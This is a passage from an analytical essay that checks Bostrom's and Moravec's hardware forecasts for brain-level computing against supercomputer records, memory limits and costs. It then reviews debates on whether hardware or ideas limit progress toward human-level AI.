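A requirement of 10¹⁴ or 10¹⁷ operations per second specifies only a processor. To turn it into a date, a forecaster has to add memory and communication, choose a computer to compare it with, and assume a rate of progress. Bostrom did all this in a few paragraphs in December 1997. His dates for the hardware have now passed, so anyone can check them.

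### Memory and data movement

An accelerator is a chip that does a great many arithmetic operations in parallel. Nvidia's H100, an accelerator from 2022, has 80 gigabytes (GB) of fast memory and can read 3.35 terabytes (TB) from it per second. It performs at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on the short, 16-bit numbers that AI programs use. Suppose somebody wants to simulate a brain with 10¹⁴ synapses on such chips, storing one byte for each synapse. The synapses take up 100 TB, so holding them takes

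100 TB ÷ 80 GB = 1,250 chips.

The program also has to read the synapses, and the number of chips this takes depends on how often it does so. If it reads every synapse every millisecond, it moves 10¹⁷ bytes per second, which takes

10¹⁷ ÷ (3.35 × 10¹²) ≈ 30,000 chips.

If the machine reads a synapse only when a spike arrives, and each synapse receives one spike per second, it moves a thousand times less data, and 30 chips are enough.

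| Chips needed for | Reading every synapse every millisecond | Reading only active synapses, at 1 spike per second |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | 1,250 | 1,250 |
| Reading | 30,000 | 30 |
| Arithmetic, at 1 FLOP per read | 100 | 0.1 |

Arithmetic is the smallest requirement in both columns. Even at 100 FLOP per read, the top of Carlsmith's range, arithmetic takes 10,000 chips in the first column and 10 in the second, a third of what reading takes. An H100 can do about 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so a program that does fewer than 300 with each byte leaves part of the chip idle.

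Bostrom's claim that speed is the bottleneck therefore fails on this chip. One reason is that he assumed a high firing rate. Another is that he assumed computers would continue to have about one byte of memory for each operation per second, as they always had. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, reported the same ratio and attributed it to customers repeatedly weighing whether the next dollar was better spent on speed or on memory. If the ratio had held, any machine fast enough for a brain would also have had roughly enough memory for one. But the H100 has one byte for every 12,500 operations per second, or for about every 840 if one counts its slower 64-bit arithmetic.

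Moravec divided a computer's memory by its speed to estimate how long it takes to go through its memory once. A computer with one megabyte per MIPS takes about one second. An H100 can read its whole memory in 24 milliseconds, so a machine with only the 1,250 chips needed for storage could read every synapse about 42 times a second. A program that has to read every synapse each simulated millisecond could still run on this machine, but it would take 24 minutes to simulate one minute of brain activity.

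One byte per synapse is probably too low. A byte can hold the synapse's weight, but the program also has to store which neuron the synapse leads to. Numbering 10¹¹ neurons takes 37 bits, which fit in 5 bytes. A program that keeps a complete list of connections therefore needs 6 bytes per synapse, or 600 TB, which fills 7,500 chips. Shorter addresses might be enough for connections between neighbouring neurons, but a brain with 10¹⁵ synapses would need ten times as much of everything.

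Spikes also have to travel between chips. At one spike per second per neuron, the brain produces 10¹¹ spikes a second. If every chip received a 5-byte message about every spike, each chip would receive 500 GB a second, ten times what a fast network link of 400 gigabits per second can carry. Programmers can avoid much of this traffic by putting connected neurons on the same chip, though how much depends on the brain's wiring.

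### Calculating the year

If computing power doubles at a steady rate, the year in which it reaches a requirement is

year = starting year + doubling time × log₂(required speed ÷ starting speed).

The logarithm gives the number of doublings still to come. For example, a requirement eight times the present speed is three doublings away.

People usually take the doubling time from Moore's law. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he predicted that it would double every two years. Bostrom pointed out that it isn't clear which doubling time the "law" refers to, or whether it concerns the density of components or the speed of the computer. He proposed restating it as exponential growth in the computing power that an inflation-adjusted dollar buys. For his own forecast, he applied doubling times of 12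 and 18 months to the speed of the fastest supercomputer, which was 1.5 × 10¹² ops in December 1997.

| Requirement | Doublings needed | Year at 12 months | Year at 18 months | Bostrom's dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ ops | 6.1 | 2004 | 2007 | 2004 to 2008 |
| 10¹⁷ ops | 16.0 | 2014 | 2022 | 2015 to 2024 |

Bostrom's dates are up to two years later than the plain arithmetic gives. He doesn't show his calculations, and the difference is too small to matter.

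A large change in the requirement moves the date relatively little. Raising the requirement tenfold adds 3.3 doublings, or three to five years at these rates, and the thousandfold gap between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ adds 10 to 15 years. An error in the doubling time matters more, because the formula multiplies it by the number of doublings still to come. An older essay in *Time*, *Toward an Intelligence Beyond Man's*, put the growth of computer power since 1946 at tenfold every eight years, a doubling every 29 months. From Bostrom's starting point, that rate gives 2012 for 10¹⁴ and 2036 for 10¹⁷.

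Bostrom thought Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about 2012, and all his dates for 10¹⁷ fall after that year. He thought that forecasting further ahead would require looking directly at what was physically feasible and accepting more uncertainty about dates.

### Checking the dates

TOP500 has ranked the world's fastest computers twice a year since 1993. It ranks them by measured speed on Linpack, a program that solves a large set of linear equations with 64-bit numbers. It also lists each machine's theoretical peak, the speed it would reach if every arithmetic unit were busy all the time.

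ASCI Red, at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, led the TOP500 list in November 1997. TOP500's *ASCI Red* page gives a measured speed of 1.34 × 10¹² FLOP/s and a peak of 1.83 × 10¹² FLOP/s, so Bostrom's starting figure lies between the two.

IBM's BlueGene/L passed 10¹⁴ operations per second in 2005, near the early end of Bostrom's range of dates. Network Computing's *Top Supercomputers Revealed* (2005) reported its speed on the November 2004 list as 7.1 × 10¹³, and TOP500 (2005) listed it at 1.37 × 10¹⁴ in June 2005.

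The date at which a computer reached 10¹⁷ operations per second depends on whether one uses peak or measured speed. According to TOP500 (2016), the Chinese machine Sunway TaihuLight had a peak speed of 1.25 × 10¹⁷ in June 2016 but a measured speed of 9.3 × 10¹⁶. Two years later, TOP500 (2018) listed Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, with a measured speed of 1.22 × 10¹⁷. Both 2016 and 2018 fall inside Bostrom's range of 2015 to 2024.

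This is a good result, although a nine-year range is not very hard to hit. Between ASCI Red in November 1997 and Summit in June 2018, the measured speed of the fastest machine doubled every 15 months on average, midway between Bostrom's two assumptions. The trend was also more accurate than a manufacturer's plan. In August 2000 Bostrom added a postscript saying that hardware was moving somewhat faster than expected, because IBM was working on a Blue Gene computer that would exceed 10¹⁵ ops in about 2005. In November 2005 TOP500 (2005) put BlueGene/L at 2.8 × 10¹⁴, a little over a quarter of that.

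Growth has slowed since Summit. TOP500's *June 2026* (2026) list has a new leader, LineShine in Shenzhen, with a measured speed of 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Comparing the leaders of the June lists gives these doubling times:

| Period | Measured speed of the leader, FLOP/s | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 to 2005 | 1.07 × 10¹² to 1.37 × 10¹⁴ | 14 months |
| 2005 to 2018 | 1.37 × 10¹⁴ to 1.22 × 10¹⁷ | 16 months |
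| 2018 to 2026 | 1.22 × 10¹⁷ to 2.20 × 10¹⁸ | 23 months |

If Bostrom's upper requirement had been a thousand times higher, the doubling times in his range would have been too short for the last part of the wait for sufficient hardware.

### Peak speed and usable speed

Linpack suits supercomputers well because it does many operations with each number it reads. LineShine runs Linpack at about 80% of its peak speed, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). Another benchmark, HPCG, does very few operations per number, so the result depends mostly on how fast the machine can move data. LineShine also ranks first in TOP500's *HPCG* (2026), but at 2.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, 1% of its Linpack speed.

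Supercomputers passed 10¹⁷ on Linpack in 2018, but on HPCG the best machine on the 2026 list is still below a quarter of that. Which benchmark is the better guide depends on the software. Large artificial neural networks spend most of their time multiplying big tables of numbers, as Linpack does. A simulation that does only one addition for each synapse it fetches is more like HPCG, though one-byte synapses would require moving less data than HPCG's 64-bit numbers. A forecaster who expects the software to be copied from a brain should therefore discount Linpack speeds much more heavily than one who expects it to come from training a network.

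Using less precise numbers, by contrast, could make a brain simulation faster. A synapse seems to store only a few bits, so the simulation is unlikely to need 64-bit arithmetic. On a version of Linpack that mixes long and short numbers, LineShine reaches 7.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, 3.6 times its ordinary Linpack result. Accelerators designed for AI gain far more. The H100's peak speed is about 15 times higher with 16-bit numbers than with 64-bit ones.

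### The best machine or an affordable one

Bostrom asked when the fastest computer in the world would match a brain. Moravec thought this was the wrong machine to track, because he expected human-like machines to make economic sense only when their computers cost about $1,000. In 1998 the best supercomputers cost tens of millions of dollars and were within a factor of a hundred of the computing power he thought necessary, and he expected their successors to pass it within ten years. But he saw no reason to use one to imitate a human "when millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available", and scientists needed those machines for physical simulations that nothing else could do.

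Katja Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, thought this threshold was far too strict. A $1,000 computer that works 40 hours a week for a few years costs about 16 cents an hour, and a human worker earns several hundred times that. She estimated that a computer able to replace a $50-an-hour worker for three years would be worth about $1 million, assuming it runs for most of the day and night. She also estimated that the price of computing was falling tenfold every four years. At that rate, a threshold a thousand times higher brings the date forward by twelve years.

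Grace is right about the economics, provided the machine can replace the worker. An experimental machine needs yet another threshold, because a government or company that wanted the first human-level machine badly enough might pay billions of dollars for it, even if human workers were far cheaper.

Fast computers are also not used for AI as soon as they exist. In an extreme case, AI research stayed at about 1 MIPS for decades. By Moravec's account, computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, while the machines AI researchers used only became cheaper, going from a few million dollars in the 1960s to $100,000 in the early 1980s and $1,000 by 1990. A forecaster who applied Moore's law to AI research in 1960 would have overestimated the computing power it used in 1990 by a factor of 100,000.

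Bostrom allowed up to ten years for this delay, or less if funders came to appreciate AI's potential. The supercomputer lists suggest a similar figure for organisations that can afford a large machine but not the largest. According to TOP500's *Highlights* (2005), the slowest machine on the June 2005 list ran at 1.17 × 10¹² FLOP/s, slightly faster than the fastest machine on the list eight years earlier, in June 1997.

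A delay of ten years also turned out to be about right for 10¹⁴. BlueGene/L reached that speed in 2005, and by 2015, on Grace's figures, meeting Moravec's whole-brain requirement cost about $3 an hour. The delay was much shorter for 10¹⁷ because AI had by then become a large business and its researchers no longer depended on small grants. TOP500 lists Eagle, a Microsoft cloud computer built with H100s, at a measured speed of 5.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

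### How Moravec's date moved

Moravec made this kind of forecast for more than thirty years, and his date kept getting later. He gives his own account of the changes in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004).

In 1974 he compared switching operations in the brain with switching in computer circuits and got about 10¹² ops. The price of transistors was falling a hundredfold every decade, and Intel had begun to sell a whole computer on a chip. He thought a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could connect a million such chips within about ten years, for a few billion dollars.

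Two years later, Moravec (1976) found a similar gap by a different method in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*. He estimated that human vision applies 10,000 simple operations to a million-point image every second. The PDP-10, the standard computer in AI research at the time, took 160 seconds to apply one operation, which made it 1.6 million times too slow. He reduced this figure by a factor of ten because a program needn't apply every operation to every part of every image. He put the overall gap between computers and intelligent nervous systems at a factor of one million, and concluded that engineers could close it in a decade. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, a later version of the essay, Moravec (1976) suggested that machines might match humans "perhaps by the next decade".

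By the end of the 1970s he could see that nobody would pay for an Apollo programme for AI. He then guessed that a supercomputer would have the computing power in about 20 years, if people put in as much effort as the weapons laboratories did. In the mid-1980s he gave up on the supercomputer too, and began to ask when an ordinary research budget would cover the cost. He also replaced his first estimate of the brain with the one based on the retina, which gave 10¹³ ops when he scaled it by neuron count. His essay published by the arts festival Ars Electronica equates this to ten thousand Cray supercomputers. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead and got 10¹⁴. Grace reports that by 2009 he thought costs had been falling more slowly since 1990, and that he moved the date later again.

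| When he made the forecast | Requirement, ops | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | Special project costing a few billion dollars | about 1984 |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | Supercomputer | about 2000 |
| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | $10,000 computer | 2020 to 2030 |
| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 computer | 2020s |
| 2009 | 10¹⁴ | Home computer | 2029 to 2039 |

Most of the delay in the table comes from the change of machine, not from failed predictions. Going from a $3 billion machine to a $1,000 one takes about 21 doublings of computing power per dollar, and raising the requirement from 10¹² to 10¹⁴ takes nearly 7 more. At the rate he observed in 1974, a doubling every 18 months, 28 doublings take 42 years. His date moved by about 46 years between 1974 and 1998, from 1984 to roughly 2030.

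His mistake in the 1970s was to expect that somebody would pay for the machine. The fastest supercomputer reached 10¹² FLOP/s in June 1997, when TOP500 first listed ASCI Red. That was thirteen years after his Apollo date and about three years before his date for a supercomputer. His estimates of how much computation thought requires were less reliable. He raised the figure a hundredfold by changing his method and then the way he scaled up from the retina, without having learned anything new about the requirement.

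Moravec's forecast of a $1,000 machine in the 2020s can nearly be checked. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card released in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999, has a peak speed of about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s on 32-bit numbers. By Grace's conversion, Moravec's 10¹⁴ instructions per second correspond to only about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, so $1,000 arguably buys enough speed already. But Moravec expected memory to grow along with speed, and his machine also required 100 TB of it. The card has 32 GB, about 3,000 times less.

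### What the hardware delivers and costs in late 2026

LineShine, the fastest machine on the public list, has enough measured speed for about 22,000 brains if each needs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, 2,200 at 10¹⁵, or 22 at 10¹⁷. Carlsmith gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed. At that level, LineShine would be about 450 times too slow for one brain. TOP500 (2026) reports no change among the ten leading machines in November.

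The list leaves out a lot of hardware. It covers only machines whose owners "happened to submit benchmark results", according to The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025), and AI companies have little reason to submit theirs. In 2024 xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, announced a cluster of 100,000 H100s. Its peak is about 10²⁰ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, and its accelerators have 8,000 TB of memory in total. The cluster could store the 10¹⁴ synapses of the worked case 80 times over, or read every one of them every millisecond using only some of its chips.

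Buyers paid very roughly $30,000 for an H100 when it was new. At that price, the 1,250 chips that hold one byte per synapse cost about $38 million, and the 7,500 that also hold the connections cost $225 million. The 30,000 chips that read every synapse every millisecond cost $900 million, and at 700 watts each they draw 21 megawatts, about a million times as much as a brain. Buildings, networks and cooling are extra. A large company could afford any of the three machines, though only the cheapest costs less than the supercomputers of the 1990s did.

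The price of raw speed has fallen much further. The table lists three machines whose prices Bostrom and Moravec recorded, plus the H100 at its 64-bit speed, and shows what 10¹⁴ ops would have cost at each machine's price per unit of speed.

| Machine | Price and speed | Cost of 10¹⁴ ops |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear weapons computer, on order in 1997 | $94 million for 3 × 10¹² | $3.1 billion |
| IBM computer for Livermore, on order in 1998 | $85 million for 10¹³ | $850 million |
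| Virginia Tech's cluster of 1,100 Macintoshes, 2004 | $6 million for 10¹³ | $60 million |
| H100, chips only | $30,000 for 6.7 × 10¹³ | $45,000 |

The Virginia Tech cluster was unusually cheap for its time. A few years later, the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology research, still put the price of a Blue Gene with slightly more than 10¹⁴ ops at $30 million.

These prices also allow a rough check on Grace's trend. In 2015 she put the cost of 1 FLOP/s for an hour at about 10⁻¹³ dollars. If that cost had kept falling tenfold every four years, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would cost about 18 cents an hour in 2026. A $30,000 chip that reaches this speed with its fastest arithmetic and lasts three years costs $1.14 an hour before electricity. That is about three years behind the trend, though newer accelerators may have closed some of the gap.

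### What may slow growth

Moravec listed some of the many times engineers had wrongly predicted the end of progress in chips. In the mid-1970s they warned that components about 3 micrometres across were close to the limit, because they were barely larger than the wavelength of the light used to make them. Laboratories already had solutions, and manufacturers adopted them when they had to. Engineers had the same worries in 1996 about components a tenth of a micrometre across. Bostrom expected the silicon technology of his day to reach its physical limit in about 2007, but thought other methods would replace it, as transistors had replaced vacuum tubes.

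The record is a good reason to distrust any given claim that the end is near. It doesn't show that the pace will hold, and processor clock speeds already rise more slowly than they did. ASCI Red's processors ran at 200 million cycles per second in 1997. LineShine's run at 1.55 billion, less than eight times as fast after 29 years. Supercomputers kept up the pace by using more processor cores, about 7,000 in June 1997 and nearly 14 million in 2026, and by doing more in each cycle. More cores help only if the work can be divided well among them. Bostrom thought brain simulations would divide easily because brains are parallel, but every additional core adds to the traffic between cores.

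Each core also needs power. BlueGene/L used 716 kilowatts in June 2005, and LineShine uses 42 megawatts, 59 times as much. In the 21 years between them, the leading machine's speed doubled 14 times. About eight of these doublings came from doing more operations per watt, and the other six from using more electricity. Without the extra electricity, speed would have doubled every 31 months instead of every 18. Efficiency doubled about every 26 months between BlueGene/L and TaihuLight, but has taken about three years to double since 2016.

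According to a June 2025 headline on The Next Platform's *Top500* page, even accelerators can't bring supercomputer performance back up to the Moore's law line. In November 2026 TOP500 counted only 27 new systems, by far the fewest in any edition. Some of this may reflect spending on machines that the list doesn't count, since an AI company that buys 100,000 accelerators and never runs Linpack adds nothing to it.

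Memory may become a tighter limit than arithmetic. Nvidia's V100, introduced in 2017, had up to 32 GB of memory and could read 0.9 TB per second. The H100 does about eight times as much 16-bit arithmetic as the V100, but reads its memory less than four times as fast and holds only two and a half times as much. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory in such chips, so a shortage at any of them can hold back the supply of accelerators. A forecaster who thinks machine intelligence will need a lot of memory should extrapolate memory per dollar, which has grown more slowly than FLOP/s per dollar.

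Funding for chip development is also limited. Bostrom noted in the 1990s that a modern chip factory could cost over $2 billion and that the industry spent $20 to $30 billion a year on research. He added that this spending would have to level off sooner or later.

A slowdown would no longer change the date for most of the range of brain estimates, because the processors needed already exist. It would matter if the requirement were near the top of the range. The fastest machine on the TOP500 list would reach 10²¹ FLOP/s in about 2043 if its speed doubled every 23 months, compared with 2035 if it doubled every 12 months. At LineShine's present efficiency, that machine would use 19 gigawatts, roughly the output of 19 large nuclear reactors. If efficiency keeps doubling about every three years, it would still need about half a gigawatt in 2043.

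## Whether enough hardware leads to the software

Supercomputers passed 10¹⁴ operations per second in 2005 and 10¹⁷ in 2018, but nobody in either year had a program that made one think like a person. Forecasters disagree about whether this should have been a surprise. Moravec held that computing power sets the pace of AI research, so researchers will write the programs once they have fast enough machines. John McCarthy, his adviser at Stanford, held that the machines were already fast enough and that researchers lacked ideas.

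### Computing power as the pacing factor

Moravec supported his claim with evidence from thirty years of robot vision. At 1 MIPS, programs could follow a white line. At 10 MIPS they could track the complicated grey patches that guide a cruise missile, at 100 MIPS they could follow a road, and at 1,000 MIPS they could roughly map the space around them. The way people wrote programs also changed as computers got faster. When ordinary computers reached 10 MIPS in the late 1980s, programs that read printed text relied on hand-designed detectors for parts of letters. Past 100 MIPS, programs began to learn unusual typefaces from examples, and the best ones soon learned entirely from examples.

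Moravec attributed the stagnation of AI in the 1970s and 1980s to limited computing power, as researchers had only 1 MIPS to work with until 1990. They had lost funding after early disappointments and again after the Vietnam War, and many also believed that the early machines should have been powerful enough. After 1990 the power available to them doubled every year, and programs began to recognise speech and drive across the country. Chess was an exception because computer companies lent their best machines for the publicity. Chess programs improved steadily from 1956 until Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Moravec credited this progress to a handful of good ideas and, above all, a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences a machine could examine.

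Bostrom adopted this explanation to argue that AI's past failure is no evidence against its future success. If 1 MIPS could never have been enough, researchers in the 1970s would have failed whether the software was easy or nearly impossible to find, so their failure gives no information about how hard it is to find. The inference is valid, but it only removes an argument against machine intelligence. It also depends on the premise that 1 MIPS was too little, which McCarthy denied.

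### McCarthy's missing ideas

As Moravec remembers it, McCarthy wrote in many essays that existing computers were adequate and that AI was waiting for theoretical breakthroughs, jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins. McCarthy was more guarded in his notes on Moravec's 1976 essay, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec was asking for. He thought the computers of the day could reach human level if people programmed them well enough, but he allowed that the shortest path might well include Moravec's million-fold increase.

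McCarthy also pointed to a test of Moravec's claim that researchers knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems and lacked only the speed to use them. A slow computer can do whatever a fast one does, given enough time and memory. On Moravec's figures, the PDP-10 would need 160,000 seconds, or just under two days, to see one picture as well as a person does. A newer model, the KL-10, would need about nine hours. McCarthy remarked that Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so if he knew the solution he should have been able to show it.

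McCarthy was right that the lack of a demonstration meant ideas were missing. But slow hardware also makes those ideas harder to find, as the same arithmetic shows. A researcher who wanted to try one program on 1,000 pictures would have waited five years for the result, and finding a good program takes many tries. Moravec compared this to building aircraft. He argued that with enough power a shingle will fly, and that engineers refine the aerodynamics best once they have bad aeroplanes to learn from. The history of flight only partly supports him. Samuel Langley's full-sized aircraft of 1903 had a 52-horsepower engine and crashed twice. Nine days after the second crash, the Wright brothers flew with about 12 horsepower, having learned to control an aircraft by experimenting with gliders.

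In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) still thought the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He said nobody could predict when AI would reach human level, since most researchers believed it needed new fundamental ideas. He took heavy computation as a sign of ignorance. Chess programs, for example, calculated to make up for a lack of understanding. He thought Go programs were still very bad because they lacked the mechanism people use to divide a position into parts and analyse them separately.

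Nine years later AlphaGo, a program by the company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Its programmers had used a great deal of hardware, neural networks and a search method that dated only from 2006, but had not supplied McCarthy's mechanism. In 2017 a successor, AlphaGo Zero, beat that version by 100 games to none while playing on 4 of Google's AI chips instead of 48. McCarthy was right that a better program would need less hardware, but DeepMind found the better program after building one that needed more.

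### Trading researchers for computers

In an exchange published as *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson objected that if hardware determines how fast AI advances, a funder could speed it up by dismissing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. Moravec answered with a small model in which human-level AI needs 10⁸ MIPS, an ordinary workstation has 100 MIPS, and the price of computing halves every year. A thousand researchers with workstations would then have to wait 20 years for enough computing power. Ten researchers with a $10 million machine each would have it after 14 years, but Moravec doubted that ten people could get through the necessary trial and error in that time.

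Hanson pointed out that the model also needed to specify how many trials the job takes and how the number of researchers affects them. If extra researchers never made each other less productive, the best plan would be to stop all research until the hardware became cheap, then hire millions of people. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly got an enormous computer. He claimed only that computing power was the "pacing factor" under the conditions of 1998.

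Hanson also thought that Moravec had picked favourable examples. Many AI researchers had avoided vision, speech and chess because they expected computing speed to limit progress there. They worked instead on problems they thought depended on how much a program knew, and nothing suggested that this knowledge would grow as fast as chips improved. Moravec replied that these researchers had dealt only with the conscious surface of thought, and that the unconscious part needs both enormous speed and terabytes of knowledge. He thus granted Hanson's point that speed is not enough. Another commentator, Włodzisław Duch, mentioned the Fifth Generation project, which had advertised how many logical inferences per second its machines would make and had produced little.

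### Software that fails as it grows

Bostrom also finds Ravetz's objection about malfunctioning IT systems in the writings of the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. He summarises it as the claim that, as computers get faster, software becomes bulky and faulty enough to cancel any gain. Part of Lanier's own complaint in *One Half a Manifesto*, published by Edge, is that belief in AI leads people to accept obvious flaws in today's software for the sake of a future that may never come.

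Bostrom replied that the argument works at best against classical AI, in which people write the rules and one wrong rule can stop the whole program. Brains work reliably although their components are very unreliable, and a program modelled on them could tolerate faults in the same way. He still admitted that software seems a harder problem than hardware or input/output.

Neural networks have largely proved him right on this. The code that defines and trains a network can be a few thousand lines long whether the network has a million learned numbers or a trillion, so the part that people must keep free of mistakes grows much more slowly than the system. Engineers can also round most of the learned numbers drastically without doing much harm. The trouble Ravetz had in mind does occur in the machinery around the network. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that unexpected failures interrupted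 a Meta training run on about 16,000 H100s 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Recovery software still kept the run going more than 90% of the time.

A network that tolerates damaged parts can still learn the wrong thing. If it produces confident falsehoods, there is no faulty line of code for a programmer to correct. Ravetz could fairly say that bugs persist in a different form, but this objection concerns reliability and gives little reason to think that capability will stop growing.

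### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011) that machines would not overtake people by 2045, the date Kurzweil had given. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* summarizes their reasoning. Human-level AI needs software, which people can get only by understanding the brain in scientific detail, duplicating brains, or creating something equivalent from scratch. Understanding the brain by 2045 would require science to accelerate massively, and Allen and Greaves expected the opposite because of what they called the complexity brake. In a passage that The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes, they write that the brain's neural structure gets harder to understand as researchers learn more, because every closer look reveals more variation.

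Kurzweil answered in the same magazine, in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity* (2011), that the brain's design can't be that complicated because it has to fit in the genome. Three billion genetic letters at two bits each come to about 750 million bytes. He estimated that removing the repetition leaves about 50 million bytes, half of them for the brain. A separate design for every circuit would take trillions of bytes, so most of the variation must come from growth and learning. He also argued that software improves. On one planning problem, a standard type of calculation ran 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988, with a factor of about 1,000 due to faster processors and the remaining factor of 43,000 due to better algorithms.

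The genome argument limits how long the description of a brain's starting state can be, but a short description can still be hard to find, just as a ten-character password can be hard to guess. The genome also works only inside a cell that already has the machinery to read it. Kurzweil's planning example comes from a field in which people could state the problem exactly and measure every improvement, and nobody can do that for general intelligence.

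In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, Lincoln Cannon (2011) disputed a different step, arguing that scanning lets people simulate systems they don't understand. His reply depends on scanners good enough for a brain. Language models have since provided a stronger reply. Companies built models that can write, program and solve mathematical problems without a detailed science of human cognition, and without much understanding of how the trained networks work inside. Allen and Greaves may have been right about the pace of neuroscience, but AI has depended on neuroscience much less than they assumed.

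### A proof that learning is intractable

Even if the objections so far are right, more computing still helps. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest, Federico Adolfi and colleagues claim to have proved that no realistic amount of computing would be enough to learn human-like intelligence from data. They call a problem intractable if the work needed to solve it grows explosively with the size of the input. If an input of n bits takes 2ⁿ steps, a computer a million times faster can handle inputs only 20 bits longer, so Moore's law is nearly useless.

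Their proof has four steps:

1. They define the task. An engineer receives perfect samples of human behaviour, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. She may use any learning method. She has to find a program, within a given length, that picks human-like behaviour noticeably more often than random guessing would.
2. They take a problem that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had proved to be hard. Somebody receives samples of inputs with yes-or-no answers, and a promise that either a short program predicts every answer or no short program does much better than a coin toss. The problem is to decide which.
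3. They suppose that the engineer has a fast method, and apply it to Hirahara's problem by calling the inputs "situations" and the answers "behaviours". If the program it finds beats chance on fresh samples, a short predictor exists. If it doesn't, none does.
4. The engineer's method would therefore solve Hirahara's problem quickly. That would give fast solutions to thousands of other problems for which most computer scientists believe none exist, so they conclude that she can't have such a method.

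The dispute is about the relabelling in step 3. Hirahara's hard samples need not resemble anything a person does, and their pattern can be as well hidden as that of an encrypted message. A method that failed on them might still work on human behaviour. Michael Guerzhoy made this objection in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), which found that the proof rests on an unjustified assumption about how the data are distributed. Repairing the proof would require defining "human-like" precisely, showing that such data are hard, and accounting for inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to find some patterns more easily than others.

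Guerzhoy's objection defeats the proof as it stands, because a problem can be hard in general but manageable in the cases people care about. No known method can quickly find the shortest route through every set of points, yet mathematicians have found a tour of 85,900 points from chip design and proved that it is the shortest. McCarthy had made a similar point about complexity theory in 2007, arguing that people and programs seem to succeed by relying on properties of problems that nobody has identified. Until somebody identifies those properties for human behaviour, whether that problem is hard or manageable remains an open question.

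### Neural networks since 2012

In 1998 Bostrom wrote that backpropagation, the usual way to train a neural network, worked for up to a few thousand neurons but didn't scale well. The method works out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts the connection accordingly. It had become popular in 1986, in the middle of the stagnation Moravec described, and LeCun used it in 1989 to train a network to read handwritten digits.

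In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton used backpropagation to train a network of 650,000 neurons on 1.2 million photographs. Its error rate in a contest was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Training took two gaming cards five or six days, or at most about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Even if the cards ran at a third of their full speed, a 1 MIPS computer would have needed about 17,000 years to do the same training. Better hardware had made backpropagation, an old method, practical for this task, although a leading supporter of the hardware-first view had expected the method to fail.

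The three researchers also needed a large collection of labelled photographs and several recent techniques. Later progress depended on ideas too. In 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues found that an ordinary network with 56 layers used more computing than one with 20 but did worse, even on the data it had trained on. After adding shortcuts that let signals skip layers, they successfully trained a network with 152 layers.

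### Telling the two views apart

Computers and research improved over the same decades, so we can't tell from AI's progress how much each contributed. The stagnation Moravec described is more informative, because computing power stayed flat while research continued. Researchers kept producing ideas, including backpropagation, but many worked well only once faster machines arrived. This fits better with the view that hardware and ideas advance together than with the view that either was the only limit.

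A more direct test is to change either the hardware or the software and hold the other fixed. If hardware was the limit, old programs should do well on new computers. Andrej Karpathy tried this in *Deep Neural Nets* (2022) by rebuilding LeCun's 1989 network. Training took three days in 1989 and about 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop, but the speed alone did not make the network more accurate. Newer techniques cut its errors by about 60% with the same data and a network of similar size. Reducing errors much further would have required more data and a larger network, and so more computing.

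The opposite test is to run new programs on old computers. Michael Hippke estimated in *Measuring Hardware Overhang* (2020) that the modern chess program Stockfish would play at Kasparov's level on a desktop computer from 1994. Such a computer had less than 100 MIPS, and Moravec credited Deep Blue with at least 30,000 times as much. For chess, then, McCarthy was right that old computers were fast enough. But Stockfish's developers test their changes by playing enormous numbers of games on fast computers, and they might never have developed the program without those computers.

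A series of old methods reaching high performance on new machines with little modification would be evidence that hardware alone was the limit. Efficient programs written by people who never had much computing power to experiment with would support McCarthy's view. If chip progress slows while research continues, forecasters will also be able to learn from a second period like the stagnation Moravec described.

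The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge took a position between the two in *Technological Singularity*. He expected the software to take many false starts and experiments, so that human-level machines would arrive only after hardware was substantially more powerful than the brain. On that view, the dates when hardware reaches 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations per second mark when the search for the software becomes easier. Estimating how long the search will take requires evidence about particular ways of getting the software.

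## Getting the software by copying a brain

Brains already run working software, so researchers might copy it, either by building a new system on the brain's general principles or by emulating a particular brain.

### Learning the brain's principles

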